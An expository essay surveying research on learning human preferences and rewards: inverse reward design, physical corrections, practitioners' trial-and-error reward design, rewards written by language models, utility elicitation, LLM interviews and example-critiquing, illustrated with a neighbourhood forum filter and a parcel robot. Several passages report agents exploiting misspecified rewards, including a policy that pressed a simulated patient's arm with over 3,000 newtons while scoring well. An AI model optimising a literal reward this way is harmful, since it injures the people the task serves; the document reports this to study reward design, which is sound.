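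The researchers acknowledge that a cautious robot will avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. Caution also makes the robot less useful as a probe, because if it always goes round the flower bed, residents have nothing to object to and their concern stays unstated. The volunteers would do better to use the 50% as a sign of what to ask about, and show residents the route through the flowers on a map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expected follow-up questions to be the most important use of the posterior.

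### Rewards that are wrong on purpose

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turned the method into a series of questions. In its example, Alice is teaching a program to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward function includes only price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop, so she adds a penalty for stops. The program then picks the $7 flight she wants, and she thinks she has finished. She has forgotten to penalize overnight flights because that omission alone had never caused a wrong choice, and on the next trip the program buys one.

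Active inverse reward design would offer Alice two rewards that both ignore stops, which the program has already learned she dislikes. One picks the $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but she prefers the $8 flight, so these wrong rewards are useful, like the filter that removes nothing, because her choice reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. If Alice only names the best of four rewards, she can give four possible answers, but if she compares them in pairs, the program can learn her full ranking, which has 24 possibilities.

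Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated users, on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features and on a navigation task. When the program asked about small sets of randomly picked rewards, it did better in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing the most informative sets improved the results further. But the simulated users answered as accurately about large sets as about small ones, which real people would not. The answers also cannot show what a user thinks of a feature that never appears in the training situation. If none of the flights is overnight, the program cannot learn what Alice thinks of overnight flights by asking her to compare them.

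### Searching for situations where the reward fails

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, dealt with this by having the program propose new situations. It repeats four steps:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the situations she has seen.
2. The program updates its posterior over what she really wants.
3. It searches many other situations for the one where her next answer should reduce its uncertainty most.
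4. She sees how the robot would behave there and revises the reward.

The parcel robot's uncertainty about flower beds is one bit, because the two possibilities are equally likely. Its uncertainty about grass is only 0.53 bits. The program would therefore tend to propose a map with a flower bed in the way instead of another lawn.

He and Dragan tried this on a simplified driving task, in which a car had to move into the left lane among other cars and obstacles. With simulated designers, their method produced better rewards than choosing situations at random or choosing those that looked hardest. Some revealing situations looked easy. On a nearly empty road with two other cars, for example, one reward led to a crash. They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. Rewards designed using their method's situations led to driving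 that broke the fewest of seven rules, such as those against collisions and leaving the road.

Some of the situations the experts rated as the clearest failures broke none of the seven rules. In several, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. The experts evidently had a standard for safe driving that was missing from the researchers' checklist, and watching the car revealed it. But each expert still had to express the objection by adjusting the reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes this easier by letting designers write a separate reward for each situation, then combining these rewards as evidence about a single true one.

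### Corrections by hand

A person standing next to a robot can object more easily, by pushing it. Losey and Bajcsy (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, point out that many robots yield to a push and then return to what they were doing. Their method instead treats the push as evidence about what the person wants, so the robot does the rest of the task differently. The robot compares the corrected movement with the one it had planned, and gives more weight to whatever the person improved. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* argues that earlier online methods ignored the connections between pushes, and so interprets several pushes together.

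A push shows what the person wants more directly than a complaint about a late parcel, because it happens at the moment of the mistake, but it is still ambiguous. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes someone dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. The same movement takes the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the robot could wrongly learn that the person wanted any of these changes. Earlier work by Bajcsy and colleagues reduced the problem by updating only the feature that had changed most.

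Ngui and colleagues suggest letting the person move the objects instead of correcting the robot's movement. If she slides the laptop out of the way and then accepts the movement, only the laptop can explain the change. They tested this in simulation with a cup beside the laptop. When a person corrected the robot's arm, none of the learning methods could determine that the laptop mattered and the cup did not. When the person moved the laptop instead, one method learned nearly the right rule. The researchers supplied all the corrections themselves, so they have yet to show that other people would find this natural. The volunteers could try this on the route map by asking a resident to move the flower bed until she is happy with the route.

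### When no known feature explains the correction

If the robot's features include path length and height above the table but nothing about laptops, it will still find the weights that best fit the push, and those weights will be wrong. Keeping a probability for every setting of the weights doesn't help, because the calculation only compares the settings with one another and doesn't check whether any of them is right.

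Andreea Bobu and colleagues addressed this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Their robot uses β, the same measure of human reliability as in inverse reward design, to estimate how well its features can explain the correction. If the push makes sense under some set of weights, β is high and the robot learns from it. If the push looks irrational under every set, β is low and the robot changes its weights only a little, because the person may have been careless or may care about something missing from its features.

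*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) added a way to learn the missing feature. When the robot's existing features cannot explain a correction, it asks the person to guide its arm from where the missing feature is strong to where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop to the far side of the table. A neural network learns a feature whose value falls steadily along each of these movements, and the robot adds it to its reward. In experiments with a real arm and with people using a simulated one, this took less data and worked better in new situations than learning the whole reward from demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the method so that a person can also teach features one by one before combining them.

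This is the closest formal equivalent of discovering an unstated value. If none of the model's features explains a correction, one is missing, as the list of debtors showed on the forum. Here, though, the person can show the missing feature instead of naming it. The moderator who can recognize a feud but not define one could do something similar by ordering a dozen messages from most like a feud to most like teasing.

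Asking for the missing feature is not always the best approach. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared this feature-learning method with one that learns from all three kinds of feedback without starting from a list of features. On a real arm, the combined method did better whenever a feature was missing, even though the simulated teacher gave the feature-learning method ten demonstrations for each missing feature. The result may not hold for people, because the simulated teacher had the correct reward and acted on it.

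### Whether watching the mistake is enough

All these methods assume that people who see a robot go wrong can respond usefully. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm that carried a mug across a table. The robot had learned from examples that gave too little information about one feature, such as the distance to a laptop. Each participant then gave new demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first performed the task with its flawed reward. In the third, it told participants which feature it was uncertain about.

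Watching the robot's flawed performance helped no more than having no guidance. On a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best available movements, the learned reward got worse by 0.016 after people watched the robot and by 0.018 when they had no guidance, but improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. This gain was small and depended on a calculation that gave the new demonstrations extra weight for the named feature.

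This is a warning for anyone who plans to show people a mistake and leave them to work out the rest. But Merker and colleagues had told everyone the four objectives at the start and reminded them before each condition, so there was no unstated value to discover. Participants also had to demonstrate the whole task again, which is harder than objecting. The study shows that people struggle to turn a mistake they have watched into a better demonstration, but not whether watching it would have reminded them of an objective they had forgotten.

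The robot found the feature it was uncertain about by looking at how much people's demonstrations varied. If a person always keeps the mug upright but passes the laptop at very different distances, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the mug. The robot cannot tell which from the demonstrations, so it asks. In the study, the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature.

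### What happens when designers adjust rewards by trial and error

The volunteers might be tempted to skip all this, watch the robot for a while and change the numbers until it does what they want. Most specialists work this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 22 had used trial and error for their latest reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gathered accounts from the researchers behind eight publications on self-driving cars, and all eight had used trial and error.

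Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people trained in the subject design a reward for a simple game. An agent lives for 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random. The designers had an hour to set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, and could watch the trained agent before trying again. Each designer tried about four rewards.

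Of the 30 final rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were close together, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. The designers of the other 16 (53%) had misstated a task that the researchers had explained to them in writing.

The usual cause was that designers ranked the four states by how good they seemed, which 83% of them did at some point. One designer gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Because the agent adds up its points over time, the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking for ever. The agent can stand by the water, hungry, and collect 0.3 again and again, whereas a trip to the food risks several steps at −1 on the way back.

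Designers also overfitted their rewards, tuning them to one learning algorithm at the expense of others. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 designers who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layout. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier reward did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031. This definition of overfitting is broad, because it counts a reward that does badly with any one of the three algorithms, even one the designer never meant to use. But a separate experiment supports the concern, since the same reward scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

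People who watch an agent are therefore reacting partly to how it learns. If the parcel robot keeps stopping at a gate, residents may blame the reward when the problem is in the training. The volunteers should check whether a mistake persists with a different algorithm before they infer a value from the residents' objections.

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since many rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others, as the theory predicts. But the results also expose a weakness in the theory, because its posterior assumes that the designer chose her numbers for the behaviour they produce and made only random errors. Designers who rank states make the same error every time, and a robot that interprets their numbers as instructions about behaviour will misread them. It would be safer to ask residents which of two routes they prefer and let a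 program set the weights.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a check that designers can run before training anything. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a game about landing a spacecraft. All 11 saw pairs of video clips with an expert's preferred clip marked, and the total points that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert. Without ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the weights and the expert agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs, so 12 agreements out of 15 would give 0.6.

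Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% of the time otherwise. Designers who saw the score also reported a 30% lower workload. The groups were tiny, and both average landing rates are very uncertain. Even with the score, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. This led Muslimani and colleagues to develop a way to learn the weights directly from the preferences.

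### When a language model writes the reward

Language models can now do the trial and error of designing rewards. A model writes several reward functions as code, a program trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best reward function after seeing the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on simulated robots and tested 30 design variations, only four of which clearly helped. Rewards from these methods typically far outperform handwritten ones, at least on the benchmark's own score.

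The score measures whether the robot did the task, and the task description usually leaves out how the robot should do it. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated both whether the robot did the task and how it did it. Of 67 policies trained for a humanoid robot, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's standard reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed as they walked and crawled. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

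Nobody had thought to write "do not crush the patient's arm", and the force reading makes the omission obvious. A capable search is a productive way to find unstated values because it follows the literal instruction so thoroughly. So the reward is the crude part of the probe, while the policy can be as skilful as the volunteers can make it, provided it acts only in simulation.

People found some mistakes easier to judge than others. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for whether a task was complete, but only 0.54 for naturalness. They were most confident about the humanoid. They gave 70 of its 73 clips the lowest possible score for naturalness and were highly confident about every one. They were highly confident about fewer than half of the clips of the robots that helped patients. These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both involved in the project, but they suggest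 that a probe should act in ways that ordinary people have experience of judging, such as walking.

Video can also hide details that viewers need to judge the behavior. Some camera angles obscured the result of the task, and an AI judge scored those clips anyway until a person noticed. The force on the patient's arm was hard to see from any angle. When the volunteers show residents a simulated delivery, they should also display the robot's speed and its distance from passers-by.

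## Compared with asking people what they prefer

A simulated delivery can take up a resident's whole evening, but she might have told the volunteers just as much in two minutes if they had asked the right question. Their first attempt at asking produced only "spam" and "abuse". Decision analysts, who help people with difficult choices, have more precise ways to ask, and language models can now conduct the interview.

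### Giving every outcome a number

An analyst usually starts by listing the attributes that matter to a choice, then works out a value function, a formula that assigns a number to each combination of attributes. The simplest kind gives each attribute some points and adds them up. When the choice involves chance, analysts call the numbers utilities.

The standard way to measure a utility is to offer a gamble. The analyst gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For an outcome in between, she asks whether the person would rather have it for certain or take a gamble that brings the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. She varies p until the person has no preference between the two, and that value of p is the outcome's utility.

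Finding someone's utilities by asking them to choose between gambles is slow. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, studied the decision pregnant women face about tests for conditions such as Down's syndrome, when the tests can cause a miscarriage. Their model describes each outcome by five attributes: the type of test, the condition of the fetus, whether the woman loses the pregnancy, whether she knows the fetus's condition, and whether she can have a successful pregnancy later. That gives 108 outcomes, and each could need a series of gambles. People's answers are least reliable near the point where they cannot choose, and the final number depends on the order in which the analyst varies the probabilities in the gambles. Doctors had often avoided these questions by using one set of utilities for everybody, which led them to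 recommend testing to every woman over 35.

### What a question is worth

Chajewska and colleagues do not try to find all the numbers. They start with a probability distribution over a woman's utilities, based on what other women have said, and ask only the question that should improve her decision most. For a yes-or-no question q, the value of information is:

VOI(q) = P(yes) × EU(yes) + P(no) × EU(no) − EU(now)

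EU(now) is the expected utility of the best decision given what the analyst already knows. EU(yes) and EU(no) are the expected utilities of the best decision after each answer.

Suppose the forum's volunteers have to decide whether the filter should keep complaints about local tradespeople. They think there is a 70% chance that residents find these complaints useful and a 30% chance that residents find them a nuisance. They score the results from 0 to 10:

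| Decision | If useful (70%) | If a nuisance (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the complaints | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Remove them | 0 | 6 | 1.8 |

If the volunteers don't ask, they should keep the complaints and expect a score of 7.6. If they ask first, they will keep the complaints after one answer and remove them after the other, for an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, so the question is worth 1.2 points. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that an analyst can safely ignore information that isn't worth the trouble of obtaining. The volunteers should therefore ask only if the loss of residents' patience counts for less than 1.2 points.

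They are also unsure whether a notice about a lost cat is worth 6 points to residents or 10, and think the two equally likely. Removing the notice scores 0, so they would keep it whatever residents said, and asking would gain them nothing. Yet the answer would remove one bit of uncertainty, while the answer to the question about tradespeople would remove only 0.88 bits. He and Dragan's program for improving rewards looked for the answer that would remove the most uncertainty, which can waste questions on matters that don't affect any decision.

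Chajewska and colleagues tested their method on utilities that 51 pregnant women had given in an earlier study. On average, the method needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions under a lenient stopping rule and 5.9 to 9.0 under a strict one, depending on the woman's age. Following the recommendation instead of the ideal choice lost at most 0.04 on average, on the scale from 0 to 1. The questions also tended to stay well away from the point where a woman could not choose, which made them easier to answer. But the answers came from the recorded utilities, so the test left out the mistakes people make when they answer in person. The method also considered only one question at a time, because planning a whole series is too hard to compute. Choosing even a single question can be hard to compute when there are very many items to recommend. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov,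 Lu and colleagues, 2019) reformulated the calculation so that standard machine-learning methods could handle it.

### When nobody can guess the odds

The volunteers' figure of 70% was only a guess. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, do without such guesses. They keep a set C of all the utility functions that fit the person's answers so far. The regret of a decision d is what the person loses by it if her true utility function is u and d*ᵤ is the best decision for that function:

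R(d, u) = EU(d*ᵤ, u) − EU(d, u)

The maximum regret of d is the largest value of R(d, u) over all u in C. The analyst recommends the decision with the smallest maximum regret, called the minimax regret decision.

In the example, keeping the complaints causes no regret if residents find them useful and 6 − 2 = 4 points of regret if residents find them a nuisance. Removing them causes 10 points of regret in the first case and none in the second. So the volunteers should keep the complaints, which limits their regret to 4 points. One truthful answer about whether residents find the complaints useful would reduce that limit to zero.

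Wang and Boutilier compared three ways of choosing questions. The most cautious picks the question whose less helpful answer reduces regret most, but it can get stuck because every available question may have one answer that doesn't help. Averaging the improvement from the two answers can also fail, by favouring a question whose useful answer is impossible. The third way weights the improvement from each answer by that answer's probability, and it performed by far the best in their tests.

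### What the list leaves out

Neither formula can select a question about something that is not in the table. Chajewska and colleagues had their five attributes before the first woman answered, and Wang and Boutilier assume a fixed set of decisions and outcomes. Until the residents' association posted its list of debtors, "private debt" was not one of the forum's attributes, so the volunteers could not calculate what a question about it was worth.

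Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani relax the assumption a little in *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*. They note that most methods express preferences in "catalog" features, although people may think in features of their own. Their system learns to define such a personal feature in terms of the catalogue's. In *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, by the same researchers, the system learns only as much of the definition as it needs for a good decision. On the forum, a moderator might use the word "feud", and the system would ask her about messages until it could roughly define a feud by the number of replies, the names mentioned and so on. She still has to bring up feuds herself, and the catalogue has to contain features that can define them.

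A crude model could supply the missing entries, and the methods for choosing questions could then determine what to ask. These methods need far fewer answers than identifying a whole rule does, because they stop once further answers would hardly improve the decision.

### Telling an AI or letting it watch

People who have a preference and know the relevant attributes may still describe it badly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. With those choices still visible, each person wrote instructions for an AI that would choose lotteries for them, and then made 13 new choices. The researchers had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predict the new choices from the person's first 13, and another predict them from the written instructions.

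The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions was right 71% of the time. The difference is statistically reliable but small, less than half a choice out of 13. A copy with no information about the person was right 65% of the time, so both the choices and the instructions helped. The choices gave better predictions for 46% of people, the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

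Two harder choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the written instructions. Two easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better or far more valuable on average, raised accuracy only to 68%. We would expect this from the value of information, because a question that nearly everyone answers the same way tells us little about any one person.

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to how people wrote about their preferences. When Claude described each person's preferences from the same 13 choices, a copy that followed its description was right 73% of the time. Claude's descriptions were also over six times as long as people's own. The gap was widest for people whose choices broke the standard theory of rational choice, for example by preferring a sure prize to a gamble but switching when both chances of winning shrank by the same proportion. These people have more complicated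 preferences to explain, and their choices reflect those preferences even if they can't explain them.

People could not tell which method suited them. Leaving out ties, 56% chose the better of the two copies to make their decisions, which is not significantly more than chance. So the volunteers shouldn't rely on residents to say whether they would rather describe their wishes or judge examples.

The experiment favours learning from concrete choices over learning from descriptions, but it did not test whether either method can find unlisted values. A lottery consists of prizes and probabilities, and the screen showed five summary figures for each lottery, so nobody had to discover that something else mattered.

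### Priorities and ratings

A chatbot's answers have many more attributes than a lottery does. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people. The participants first rated how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100.

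Of all the features the researchers measured, length had the strongest link with the scores, although the survey had no question about it. Among answers to the same question, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the question came next, at 3.7 points. People had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average, but cautionary phrases made almost no difference to the scores they gave.

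These results do not show that people misreported their priorities. People did not find answers with more cautionary phrases safer, so the phrases were a poor measure of what they meant by safety. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people who said a quality mattered more to them gave relatively higher scores to models that others thought strong in it. Length may also stand in for other qualities, since people found longer answers more factual and informative. Likewise, a resident who says she cares about rudeness may be right, even though she has not told the volunteers which words or phrases a filter should look for.

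The survey's seven qualities did not include length, but people raised it when they commented on the answers in particular conversations. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for more detail gave it more. Their priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this, so the comments were more useful on this point.

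None of this information helped much in predicting which of two answers a person would prefer. A general model that ignored individual differences was right for 65.8% of pairs. Adding stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy, and adding written comments improved it by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model improved it by 1.11. However, half of the participants had held six conversations or fewer, and the language models dated from 2023. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, but a handful of conversations was not enough to measure them for any one person.

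### Interviews by language models

An interviewer that can ask about anything does not need a fixed list of attributes. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes and then predicted their judgements on new cases. It asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up borderline cases for the person to judge. The 388 participants were split among these methods and several comparison methods, and each was asked about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

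GPT-4 made better predictions from a completed interview than from people's own written instructions in six of ten comparisons. Interviews using yes-or-no questions led to better predictions on all three subjects, though the difference was not always statistically significant. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less so. They also said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of.

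For email addresses, predictions based on the written instructions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information at all. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted an invented address that ended in ".edu". That address was a counterexample to the written rule, found without a filter rejecting anyone's email.

Popowski, Wu and colleagues ran a larger test with a more realistic product in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). Each of 400 people described a feed they would like to read on the social network Bluesky. Half then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The other half wrote a second description using a list of similar points to consider. The researchers built a feed from each of a person's two descriptions and showed the feeds side by side.

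Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the feed that came from it, 29% preferred the feed from their first description and 23% had no preference. They also disliked fewer of its posts (22% against 28%). The written list made no significant difference: 33% preferred the second feed and 28% the first. Many participants wrote much the same thing again. Category names had helped people list more objectives in Bond and colleagues' experiments, but here a general reminder did not lead to a better feed. The interviewer could follow up on what each person had said. For example, it asked someone who wanted sports news which leagues he meant, and he later complained that his first feed had been mostly about soccer.

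The interview sometimes led people to specify too much. One person who wanted posts about Star Wars got more of them from the first description, because the extra preferences in the second diluted the main one. Others found the new feed repetitive. Popowski and colleagues point out that their interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could encourage people to ask for posts that nobody had written. They describe the interview as "an abstracted form of prototyping", and one thing it leaves out is which posts exist. A crude filter run on last month's messages avoids this problem, since residents react only to things that people actually posted.

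### Questions attached to a rough draft

A system can also ask about preferences within the thing it is designing. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, built a system that designs small apps on request and marks the decisions it has made on the user's behalf. At a mark, the system might offer another layout, leave a slot empty or ask about a budget it has assumed. Twelve people used it for three tasks each. They acted on 139 of 330 marks, and when they rated the preferences involved, they said that 63% had come to mind only when they saw the mark.

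In an earlier study, ten people looked at finished apps and explained why they would leave them alone. One said that he expected rounded corners and shadows in a finished product, and that plain boxes would have made him feel free to change things. The 12 users of the new system likewise took a rough sketch as a sign that the design was still open, and acted on 47% of the sketches. People may hold back criticism of something that looks complete, which would be a reason for crudeness separate from the information in an error. The evidence is slight, because the samples were tiny, nobody used a version without marks for comparison, and people are not reliable judges of whether they had a preference before they saw a suggestion.

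### Qualities that people recognize but cannot define

Asking people what they prefer should work worst for values they cannot put into words. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) studied "soft attributes", such as the originality of an essay, which readers can reasonably interpret in different ways. In a first study with 62 people, the descriptions that readers rated as softest also drew the most distinct interpretations.

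The researchers then built Attrify, which estimates how soft a description is and asks for clarification until it can write a small program that scores essays by that description. They compared it with an ordinary chat that wrote such a program after every message. Thirty-two people used both. Their ratings did not differ significantly, and for a similar task 16 would choose the ordinary chat and 12 would choose Attrify.

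Further questions did not steadily make the descriptions clearer. From one answer to the next, the estimated softness rose 46% of the time and fell 48% of the time. One participant began with "strong reasoning", then also required empirical evidence, credible sources and a way of combining the findings. Each addition was sensible but could mean several things, so the estimate rose from 39 to 62 out of 100. Attrify kept asking another participant how to tell that an essay was good, and the participant felt they were facing "its fundamental absence of taste".

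The resulting programs were very crude. Of the programs participants built with the two systems, 63% relied on fixed lists of words, and 38% gave a score of zero to more than half of the essays in a sample. Yet participants had accepted about nine in ten of the programs offered to them. They approved each one from a description of how it worked. The scores appeared beside the essays, but a column of zeros may not have looked like a mistake. If the system had labelled a moving essay "not moving", participants might have had more to say. The moderator who knows a feud when she sees one would probably also do better with wrongly sorted messages than with another question about what a feud is.

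### Effort, rare cases, unlisted values and safety

Nobody appears to have compared a good interviewer with a crude model on the same task, so a comparison has to rely on what each can do in principle and on studies of each alone.

Asking questions takes much less effort when the attributes are already on the list. Chajewska and colleagues often needed only two or three questions, and Li and colleagues' interviews took five minutes. A live filter requires less work from each resident, who can ignore it until something annoys her, but complaints come in slowly.

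The volunteers can also learn about rare cases sooner by asking questions, because they can describe an unusual message to residents this evening instead of waiting for one to arrive. But they or a language model must think of the message first.

The best argument for the crude model is that it can reveal values people leave out when asked to list them, but other methods can do this too. Some participants in studies by Li and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues said the system's questions or suggestions made them think of new things, though a suggestion can create a preference as well as uncover one. The crude model adds material that neither the residents nor an interviewer made up. The association's list of debtors came from the forum itself, and it is hard to imagine a general interview uncovering it.

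Questions are clearly better where a mistake could hurt someone. Analysts ask patients whether they would take a pill that might cure or kill them, without giving anyone the pill. The volunteers can ask whether the filter should remove a post revealing the new address of a woman who has left a violent husband, but a live filter could bring out that concern only by letting such a post through. Showing residents how the filter would treat an invented post is just as safe, and it gets their reaction to a particular case instead of a general opinion. The two can differ, as they did for the person who wrote ".com" and then accepted ".edu".

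The volunteers therefore have good reason to begin with questions, especially about dangerous posts, and then run the crude filter over old messages to find what the questions missed. When a resident objects to the list of debtors, the volunteers can add private debt to their attributes and ask her two or three more well-chosen questions. That should be enough to find out whether she minds the names, the amounts or the association posting the list at all.

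## Compared with critique-based feedback

The resident who objected to the list of debtors would have given a critique if she had added "it shouldn't give people's names", and the volunteers would have had fewer questions left to ask. Designers of recommender systems, which help people choose products or homes, have used critiques to discover preferences since the 1990s, and researchers now train language models on critiques too. In both fields, people usually see the best output the system can produce and suggest how to improve it. With a probe, the volunteers show people the output they expect to learn most from, even if it is a bad one.

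### Finding a home by complaining

In example-critiquing, a system proposes an item, the person says what she would change, and the system proposes another. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, illustrate it with a student looking for housing. She tells the system only that she wants a low rent. She would also like an unfurnished place less than ten minutes from the university, but she has not said so. Of the seven places available, D would suit her best:

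| Place | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| B | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes |
| C | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| D | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| E | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No |
| F | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes |
| G | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

Some systems keep no record of past critiques and propose the apartment most like the current one that also meets the latest complaint. Such a system starts with A, the cheapest. The student complains that A is furnished, so it proposes C. She complains that C is too far away, so it proposes G, another unfurnished apartment. She complains that G is too expensive, so it proposes C again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely without the student seeing D.

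Viappiani and colleagues avoid the circle by storing each critique as a soft constraint, a function that gives an item a penalty according to how badly it violates a preference. If the student wants at least 30 square metres but could put up with slightly less, the penalty for a floor area of x might be:

- 1 if x is below 25
- 0.2 × (30 − x) if x is between 25 and 30
- 0 if x is above 30

A home of 28 square metres would then get a penalty of 0.4. The system combines the penalties, for example by adding them, and proposes the home with the lowest total.

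Suppose the penalty for rent rises evenly from 0 at 400 francs to 1 at 800, the penalty for furniture is 1, and every minute beyond ten adds 0.2, up to a maximum of 1. On rent alone, A has the lowest total. When the student complains about the furniture, A's total rises to 1, and C and D tie for the lowest at 0.5. If the system then shows her C and she complains about the distance, C's total rises to 1.3. D stays at 0.5, so the system proposes it next.

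The forum's volunteers could get stuck in a similar circle. If they loosen the filter on Monday because it removed the bake sale notice, and tighten it on Tuesday because an advert got through, the filter may remove the bake sale notice again on Wednesday. To avoid this, they need to keep a record of every complaint and check each new version against all of them.

Viappiani and colleagues also use the example to criticize systems that ask a fixed list of questions. Asked whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment, the student might say "apartment" because apartments are more likely to be unfurnished, although she does not mind which type she gets. Her answer could lead the system to C or even G. If the system shows her a furnished room instead, she can complain about the furniture.

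### Suggestions that people might want

Critiques can still miss a preference if all the options shown are alike. Someone looking for a cheap laptop may see only models that weigh about three kilograms, and never ask for a lighter one because she does not realize she could have it. Viappiani and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the influence of something shown earlier on a later judgement. They propose showing a few suggestions beside the best matches. A good suggestion has a high chance of becoming the best match if the person states one more preference, though it is not the best match for those stated so far.

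They estimate that chance as:

P = 1 − Π(1 − Pₐ × δₐ)

The product covers every attribute a that the person has not mentioned. Pₐ is the probability that she has a preference about that attribute, and δₐ is the probability that such a preference would put the item ahead of every item that currently beats it. In the housing example, A and B beat D on rent. Viappiani and colleagues set every Pₐ to 0.5. For D, they set δₐ to 0.5 for its type, 0.2 for its distance and 0.5 for its lack of furniture, so D scores 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.49. C scores 0.45, B 0.13, F 0.03, and E and G both score 0.

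Other ways of choosing suggestions do worse here. A system that shows extremes would suggest F because it is closest to the university, but F is expensive and furnished. A system that looks for variety would suggest E, which differs from A in every respect. But C is also unfurnished and costs less than E, so E would mislead the student about the price of an unfurnished apartment.

In simulations with 200 made-up items, each simulated user had nine preferences. Suggestions chosen by two versions of the formula uncovered 91% and 93% of them, compared with 54% for varied suggestions, 22% for extremes and 5% for random ones. But the researchers programmed the users to state a preference whenever it would make one of the suggestions the best item. The formula selects exactly such items, so it was almost certain to do best.

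Studies with real students provide a better test. In an online study, 63 people used a housing website with or without suggestions. On average, they added 1.46 preferences to their initial ones if they saw suggestions and 0.64 if they did not. In a supervised study, 40 people each used two versions of the site. One showed the six best matches, and the other showed the three best matches and three suggestions. They stated 5.8 preferences on average with suggestions and 4.8 without. Afterwards they read through all 100 places and said which one they really wanted. The researchers then calculated how many people had already found that place with each version:

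| Order of use | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

Viappiani and colleagues report that suggestions improve people's chance of finding their favourite "by up to 78%". This is the relative increase from 45% to 80%, or 35 percentage points, in the group that began without suggestions. That group had already practised by the time it saw suggestions. Comparing the two groups' first attempts removes the effect of practice and gives 45% without suggestions against 72% with them, a difference that could still be due to chance with about 20 people in each group. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though, because the other group did slightly worse on its second attempt.

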